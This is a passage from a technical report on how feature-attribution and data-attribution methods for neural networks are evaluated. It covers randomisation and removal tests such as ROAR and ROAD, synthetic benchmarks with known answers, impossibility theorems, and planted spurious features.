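Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability from 0 to 1. A reliable test's results stay stable after a minor disturbance to the input or model and change after a severe one. Averaged over their 16 combinations of network, data and attribution methods, the original test scored 0.61, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65. The improvements are small, and all three tests remain far from perfectly reliable.

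Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation changes a method's attributions at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested, including Guided Backpropagation, passed by this standard because its attributions changed to some degree. Used this way, the test would still reject an edge detector, but it doesn't help anyone choose among common methods.

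### Random language models

Researchers have checked the scores they give to interpretations of language models by comparing trained networks with random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes this comparison for the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's internal state. Automated metrics typically have another language model describe each feature, then measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active. According to the paper, these metrics do not separate trained transformers from random ones.

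The descriptions may still be true. A transformer with random weights receives the words of the text, and its internal state can retain information about them. A feature that is active on the word "river" is easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing about rivers. A high score alone is therefore no evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Anyone who reports such a score should also report the score for a random model with the same architecture.

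### Deleting and inserting features

A removal test keeps the model fixed and changes the input. In a deletion test, we rank the pixels by attribution, replace them step by step from the highest-ranked down, and record the output after each step. An insertion test starts from an image with all the pixels replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first. If the attribution is correct, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

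A common deletion score adds up the drops in output, each measured from the original output, and divides by the number of steps plus one. Suppose a classifier gives a dog a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 as we delete three pixels. The drops are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so the score is 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. If deleting three random pixels gives drops of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, the score is 0.11.

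A score well above the random one suggests that the method found pixels the output depends on, at least with this kind of replacement. A low score can mean that the attribution is wrong or that the replacement failed to remove the information. If we replace the pixels along the edge of a dog with an average colour, for instance, the edge is often still visible.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that such details determine which method scores best. They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, deleting the highest-ranked pixels first. Gradient × input scored best when they replaced the deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP scored best when they used random colours.

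They also deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first. In this test, the output should stay high for longer if the attribution is correct. The order of the methods nearly reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP) did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last. The edge detector did well because it ranks areas of uniform colour lowest, and deleting these removes little that a classifier needs.

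The signs of the attributions contributed to the reversal. SHAP and gradient × input give negative values to pixels that should count against the class, so the test deleted these pixels first. Deleting them should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for an increase. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, the two methods did better than random deletion.

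### Retraining after removal

Replacing pixels also produces off-distribution inputs, so the output may fall only because the network has never seen an image with grey holes. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to address this. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the researcher computes an attribution for every training image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the attributions identified pixels that carried important information.

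The new model has been trained on altered images, so they are no longer unlike its training data. But it is a different model, and it may use features that the original did not. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first feature, so ROAR removes it. The new model learns to use the copy, its accuracy does not fall, and the correct attribution gets the worst possible score.

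The same would happen with the two-image network from Zhang and colleagues, because a new network could learn to use the central objects once the edge objects were gone. Similarly, the retraining by Meggetto and colleagues shows that their kind of model did not need information about the songs to predict music skips, but the original model may still have used that information.

Retraining therefore comes closer to testing the data itself, because it measures whether a feature carries information about the label that the other features cannot replace. A feature can do this without being associated with the label. In the suppressor example, with a noise standard deviation of 5, removing x2 and retraining would reduce accuracy from 100% to about 58%. ROAR would therefore count x2 as important, but Haufe and colleagues would not.

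ROAR also requires training a new network for each attribution method and each amount of removal. It scores a method as a whole, so it can't be used to check whether the attribution for one particular image is correct. The shape of the removed area can reveal the label to the new network, for example when that area is shaped like a dog.

A later test, ROAD (for "remove and debias"), avoids retraining and tries to make the removal less conspicuous by filling each removed pixel with a slightly noisy blend of its surroundings, as Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. Their version removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the lowest-ranked and once with the highest-ranked. The score is the output in the first case minus the output in the second, averaged over the four percentages. If the outputs are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8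 and 0.5 in the first case and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the second, the score is 0.54.

ROAD scores the original model, so it still tests attributions for the model being explained. The filled images may still be off-distribution, though less obviously than images with grey holes. The score also depends only on how the attributions rank the pixels, so attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 for two pixels get the same score as attributions of 0.51 and 0.49.

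### Comparing removal tests with a known answer

On real data, we can't tell whether a removal test ranks attribution methods correctly. Zhang and colleagues could check this on their hand-set colour-counting network because they knew the correct attributions. They built one version that ignores any colour it was not designed for, and another with extra channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and feed into the counting through random connections. In the second version, replacing a pixel with an unfamiliar colour changes the output unpredictably, which imitates how a trained network may react to off-distribution inputs.

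They ranked the attribution methods by their F1 scores against the pixels that truly raise the output, and compared this ranking with those from three removal tests. The third test, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of N pixels and checks whether the change in output correlates with the total attribution of the removed pixels. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means a removal test ranked the methods in the correct order.

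| Reaction to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The unpredictable reaction lowered all three correlations and made insertion useless for ranking the methods. Insertion was probably affected most because it starts with every pixel replaced, while deletion starts from the real image. Insertion's early steps therefore all use images far from anything the network was designed for.

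Even without the unpredictable reaction, the agreement was far from complete. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the comparison itself, because the F1 score depends on the sizes of the attributions, while insertion and deletion depend only on their order. Sensitivity-N also uses the sizes, which may be why it agreed best. We should also treat the exact figures with caution, because two unrelated rankings of ten methods, for example, would have a correlation of at least 0.42 about one time in nine. But the change was in the same direction for all three tests, and that direction is what we would expect if off-distribution inputs cause errors.

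Domeniconi and colleagues made a similar comparison with trained networks. Their images show one of six kinds of geometric shape, such as a filled circle or an empty square, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds have the same distribution for every class, so they carry no information about the label. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images. The researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct attribution, ran ten attribution methods on each network, and scored the maps against the shape. They then calculated how strongly these scores correlated with those of several metrics that need no known answer.

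Average Drop, a widely used metric, did worst. It multiplies the image by the attribution map, so that only highlighted areas remain visible, and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map with a value of 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score without identifying anything. Average Drop also had the lowest correlation when the comparison was repeated on FunnyBirds, with that benchmark's own score as the reference.

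Combining Average Drop with other metrics does not necessarily solve the problem. ADCC, an earlier combined metric, also rewards maps that highlight little of the image and maps that stay similar when the method runs again on the highlighted areas. Domeniconi and colleagues tested both metrics on 1,000 photographs, using a map that is 0.5 at all but two pixels. This map darkens the photograph evenly, so a network can still recognise it, but the map counts as highlighting only half of the image. Its scores on both metrics were comparable to those of real attribution methods.

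They therefore propose ARCC, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD and takes the harmonic mean of the three parts. With invented but plausible values, the half-grey map might score 1 for similarity, 0.5 for highlighting little and 0.9 for a small drop, giving an ADCC of 0.73. Replacing the 0.9 with a ROAD score of 0.02 would give an ARCC of only 0.06, because a harmonic mean is low whenever any part is close to zero.

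ARCC had the highest correlation with the known answer on the shapes and was about level with ROAD on FunnyBirds. The shapes result is less certain because Domeniconi and colleagues designed both ARCC and the dataset. A network could also recognise a square from one corner, in which case a map that correctly highlights only that corner would lose points. The evidence against Average Drop is stronger, since it came last on both datasets and always gives a perfect score to a map of ones.

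### Disagreement among the tests

These tests can favour different attribution methods, which suggests that they don't all measure how correct an attribution is. Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a removal test that replaced patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the weight test but clearly beat Gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the removal test.

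Two removal tests can disagree with each other. Tomsett and colleagues compared the deletion score with a second score, which replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the changes in output with the pixels' attributions. Across images, the correlation between the two scores was 0.34 for the plain gradient and 0.00 for SHAP. When they changed only the replacement colour, the correlation between the two versions of the deletion score was between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the attribution method.

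The tests also rank the methods differently from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a test gives the same ranking for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to tell apart from the other methods. A method can therefore be clearly the best on average over 10,000 images even if it is often not the best for a particular image. The study used one network and one dataset, so these values may differ for others.

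The number of available tests makes the disagreement harder to deal with. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduced or modified a metric for explanations, and sorted the more than 400 metrics into 41 groups by how they work. Eighteen groups mainly measure whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, more than for any other property. The rest mainly measure other properties, such as how short an explanation is, how plausible people find it and how stable it is. The table shows the groups closest to the tests in this report.

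| Group of metrics | Publications proposing a version |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a dataset that has a known answer | 119 |
| Removal guided by the attribution | 75 |
| Retraining after removal | 10 |
| Scrambled weights | 5 |
| Scrambled data or labels | 2 |

These counts cover publications that proposed a version of each test, not those that only used one. The 75 publications on removal give a researcher many choices, including what to replace the pixels with, how many to remove, in what order, and whether to keep the signs of the attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues note that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a researcher who tries several versions can usually find one that favours the method they prefer.

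Fixing these choices before seeing any results prevents this, but the chosen version may still be unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues recommend checking reliability on one's own model and data. For a removal test, this means using at least two kinds of replacement, adding an edge detector and a random ranking to the methods compared, and measuring how consistently the test ranks the methods across images. If the order of the methods changes with the replacement, or if the edge detector ranks near the top, the test cannot be used to choose an attribution method for that model.

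## Whether success on synthetic data carries over to real data

Removal and randomisation tests are unreliable enough that a researcher may prefer to trust a method's score on synthetic data. How much the researcher can infer from that score about real data depends on whether the method passed or failed.

Failing one fair test refutes the claim that a method works in general. A test is fair if its known answer describes what the trained model uses and its score measures the quantity that the method estimates. A method that fails may still work elsewhere. For example, gradient methods missed a cancellation in networks whose weights were set by hand, but mostly found it in trained networks.

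Passing a synthetic test shows only that the method worked on that model and task. To conclude that it will work on a hospital's scans, we must also assume that the scans and their model resemble those in the test in the respects that decide whether the method succeeds. Test designers don't always aim for this resemblance. Lee and colleagues, for example, write that they want a controlled environment, not a copy of real-world scenarios. The table lists the respects that matter most often.

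| Respect | Typical toy task | Why a difference can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated features | Independent features | A model can use either of two features that carry the same information |
| Interactions | Few or none | A method that fits a straight line misses them |
| Number of candidates | 2 to 20 features | An irrelevant candidate has more chances to come first |
| Model size | A small network | There are more ways to compute the same output |
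| Training noise | Clean labels | The model may depart from the designer's formula |

The effect of the number of candidates is easy to underestimate. Suppose each irrelevant candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outranking the correct one, independently of the others. The correct candidate then ranks first 98% of the time among 20 candidates, but less than 1% of the time among 5,000.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to both must either change from one model to the other or leave the pair unordered. This problem never arises in synthetic data with independent features.

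We can also compare how the same methods rank on synthetic and real data. Katakam's results make this possible for five methods, although the removal test on real data measured the overall importance of features rather than attributions for single predictions. The ranking on the linear synthetic task has a rank correlation of −0.8 with the ranking on the income dataset and 0.7 with the ranking on the credit card dataset. Neither correlation means much because the scores on real data were so close together. But a researcher with only one of the real datasets could have concluded that the synthetic ranking carries over or that it reverses, depending on which one they had.

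### When a model relies on several objects

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) made a toy task harder in steps. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Each of seven rules assigns a label to most or all of the 12 combinations of objects. Two of the rules depend on a single object, such as "1 if the large box is present". The other five depend on several, such as "1 if both boxes are present".

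A separate network was trained on each rule and tested on new images of every labelled combination. Accuracy was close to 100% for most combinations, and the lowest was 90%. Because the combinations include images that differ in only one object, these results are good evidence that the networks follow the rules.

Kim and colleagues then ran 15 attribution methods and variants. They counted a method as passing on a combination if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. This threshold is demanding because the large box covers only 2.4% of the image. With the single-object rules, most methods passed on average, and one version of DeepLIFT passed on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. With the other five rules, only one of the 75 method-rule pairs passed on every such combination.

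Part of the success on the easy rules probably comes from the black background. Gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation did badly even with one relevant object. The better methods include gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, these two give black pixels no attribution, regardless of what the network does. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst result fell far below one half, even with the single-object rules.

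Some of the failures on the harder rules may not be errors. Under one rule, the letter matters only if the large box is absent. If the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it. For an image with the large box and a B, the label is 0 and the known answer is the large box alone. Thirteen of the 15 methods had their lowest score for this rule on that combination. Suppose the baseline is an image with an A and no boxes, which also has label 0. Changing only the letter to B gives 1, while adding the large box gives 0 with either letter. The exact Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for the letter and −0.5 for the box. Only half of the attribution falls on the box, so a method that computed Shapley values perfectly would fail.

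Kim and colleagues suggest that scores on their black images are roughly an "optimistic upper bound" for more complicated real cases. The stadium images support this, but real data differs from synthetic data in more than its background. The safer conclusion is that a method that succeeds with one relevant object may fail with several, so a designer who doesn't know how many objects the real model uses should test the method with one and with several.

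### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Attribution to training examples allows a similar experiment. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a newly named function always returns a certain value. No other text contains these facts, so the model can learn them only from the documents that state them. They then asked the model about each fact in a new format, and each attribution method ranked the training documents by their influence on the answer. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that the method places in its top N.

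The experiments changed one property of the training data at a time. With 50 facts, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 with one document per fact and below 0.1 with 50. The recall of EK-FAC, which corrects gradients for the curvature of the loss, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Random ranking would score 0.02 in both cases, so the larger pool of documents does not explain the drop. Adding distractors, which are documents in the same format as the questions but about other functions, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. Increasing the number of facts had a weaker effect. The number of candidates is therefore too crude a measure of difficulty, because candidates that look like the question reduce recall more than unrelated ones.

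On a second task, in which the model learned invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32. BM25, a search formula that matches words and doesn't use the model, did well on both tasks because each fact contains distinctive words. Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether BM25 beats gradient methods, and they differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

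Yu and colleagues found that the results were poor partly because the usual methods average over every word in a document, but only a few words state the fact. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. If the model has learned the fact so well that p is 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient for that word to a hundredth.

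They replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient lacks cross-entropy's factor of 1 − p. They also averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with distractors, the first change raised GradDot's recall from 0.01 to 0.35, the second raised it to 0.30, and the two together raised it to 1.00.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the improvement carried over on FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing benchmark from another group. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy fell. With the largest removal, accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK used the new loss, compared with 8% without it. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six percentage points in either direction. Both changes had worked on the synthetic data, but only the new loss carried over.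 Yu and colleagues suggest that the value of selecting tokens depends on how widely the evidence is spread within a document, which may differ between the two benchmarks.

### Where training data came from and what it did

Yu and colleagues' known answer records which documents state a fact, but not how much each one affected the model. With 50 documents per fact, the model might answer just as well if any single one were removed. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured both the origin of training data and its effect.

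Bouadi and colleagues studied a tabular foundation model, which learns from many small tables how to predict labels in a new one. Its training data consisted of 5,000 synthetic tasks, each with a record of how a program had generated it. The record shows, for example, whether the task contains a shortcut, a feature that gives away the label for the wrong reason. To measure the tasks' effects, they removed tasks, retrained the model from scratch and tested it on 22 real datasets.

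Removing the 5% of tasks that influence functions (a gradient-based method) ranked highest lowered the average AUC by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs. Influence functions therefore identified synthetic tasks that mattered for real predictions, although the effect was small.

The table shows the results for behaviour involving shortcuts. The middle column gives the share of shortcut tasks in each method's top 5%, divided by their share of all tasks. If 20% of all tasks had shortcuts and 36% of the top tasks did, the figure would be 1.8. The last column shows how much more AUC fell when the highest-ranked shortcut tasks were removed than when random shortcut tasks were removed.

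| Method | Concentration of shortcut tasks | Extra fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1.60 | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 1.81 | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 1.10 | 0.008 |
| Similarity of representations | 1.00 | −0.002 |

TracIn was best at finding tasks with the right origin, while influence functions were best at finding tasks whose removal mattered. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that the two measures need not rank methods alike. The evidence for this is thin, because only the top two methods swap ranks and the extra falls from removing the tasks they picked differ by just 0.007. Regardless of these figures, a method that finds tasks with the right origin may not find the influential ones. A task can contain a shortcut that the model also learned from a hundred other tasks, so removing that one task may change little.

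### What an impossibility theorem rules out

These experiments show that success on synthetic data may not carry over to real data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some popular methods, no amount of success on simple models can guarantee reliable answers about complex ones.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

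The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The baseline must also include some values outside the range of interest.

Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than a coin flip at telling how the output responds to nearby changes in a feature. For example, the user might have to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. The user has a lowest chance of being right across all models where the output rises, and another across all models where it falls. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves (0.5 + 0.5).

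In a small example, three models use only an applicant's income, in thousands, to predict the probability that a bank approves a loan. The applicant earns 40, and the baseline income is 50. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's output at 40 minus its output at 50.

| Model | Output at 38 | At 40 | At 42 | At 50 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
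| A | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.10 | +0.20 |

A small rise in income helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B, but the two models' attributions are the same. Models A and C give this applicant the same results at incomes between 38 and 42, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the model's behavior at an income of 50, which doesn't affect the result of a rise to 42.

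If the model were linear, we could infer its behaviour at 42 from its behaviour at 50, and the attribution would be correct. The theorem applies only to richer classes of models, so a method can pass every toy example with a linear model and still have no guarantee of working on a neural network.

The theorem covers the worst case, which trained networks might avoid. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image test was particularly hard because it treated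 each pixel as a separate feature.

Despite these results, each attribution in the table correctly compares the applicant with the baseline, and a user who wants that comparison can rely on it. The theorem applies only to methods that are complete and linear, which excludes the selection weights of a mixture of experts.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the end task precisely and then querying the model directly. For the loan applicant, this means running the model at incomes of 38 and 42. They also consider a harder case, in which ten pixels might contain a watermark and the model's output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. By their formula, five evaluations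 would be enough for a single feature, which suggests that each extra feature multiplies the number by about 2.5. Twenty pixels would then take around 200 million.

### Planting a feature in the real dataset

When direct queries take too many resources or the question is too vague, a researcher can instead make the test more like the real case, for example by planting a feature in real data, as Zhou and colleagues did with watermarks. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text: the researcher inserts words that reveal the label, confirms that the model uses them, and checks whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. The rest of the data keeps its natural correlations and noise.

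But the researcher in such a test knows what to look for, unlike a user searching for an unknown fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this difference with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

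The table shows how closely attributions for images with a tag resembled a map that highlights only the tag, using the structural similarity index.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

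All four methods highlight the tag in the dog photographs almost as much for the normal networks, which ignore it, as for the networks that rely on it. Testing only the networks that rely on the tag would make the methods seem to work, so a test with a planted feature also needs a model that does not use the feature. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

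Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the networks that relied on a planted signal, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about such signals. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty model. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-chosen concept affects the output.

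*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown signals, and its conclusions are more optimistic about some of them. Since the answer may depend on the measure, the most relevant test is to give the attributions to people who don't know which model has the planted feature and count how often they find it.

### Fitting the generator to real data

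Planting a feature also changes the model, because it has to be trained on the altered data. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) lists changing the model's function and changing its input distribution as faults a benchmark should avoid. A generator fitted to real statistics, as with Liu and colleagues' synthetic wines, reduces the change in input distribution and gives the designer a known answer for every input.

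For Afchar and Hennequin's film model, a designer could simulate ratings that depend on descriptions for some pairs of users and films and on personal taste for others, and record which pairs are which. If the simulated ratings resemble the real ones, a content-only model trained on them should have a hit rate near 0.386 and an ordinary network one near 0.715, as with the real data. If the content-only model reached 0.60, descriptions would be far more informative than in the real data, and we could infer little about real films from a good attribution score.

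Synthetic data that matches real data on a few statistics can still differ on others, so the designer should also vary each statistic around its real value. If the same method stays best when the correlations or the label noise are somewhat higher or lower, an imperfect match matters less.

### Calibrating a proxy check

The remaining option is to measure how well a proxy check predicts correctness on synthetic data, where the correct answer is known, and then use the proxy on real data. ARIA did this with four methods, which is too few. A correlation has to reach about 0.65 with ten methods, or 0.36 with 30, to be unlikely to arise by chance. The methods should also differ in kind, because ten variants of Integrated Gradients are closer to one independent data point than to ten.

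The calibration also has to cover several models and datasets. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compares eight methods in removal tests, using six network architectures and four datasets. The rankings often differed between settings but were very consistent across checkpoints from the same training run. Testing a proxy on twenty checkpoints of one network can therefore make it look far more dependable than it is.

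Calibration can also show which uses of a proxy are safe. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026) considers paying the owners of weather sensors according to how much their data helps a forecast. It compares a proxy, Integrated Gradients, with the measured effect of removing data from two forecasting models. In one setting, the rank correlations were only 0.36 and 0.25, although the two measures agreed on 72% and 77% of the top locations. For single forecasts, the average correlation was 0.02. The paper's explanation is noise in the measured effects, not a fault in the attributions. On this evidence, the proxy could help identify the most valuable locations over a long period, but nobody has shown that it can divide the credit for a single forecast.
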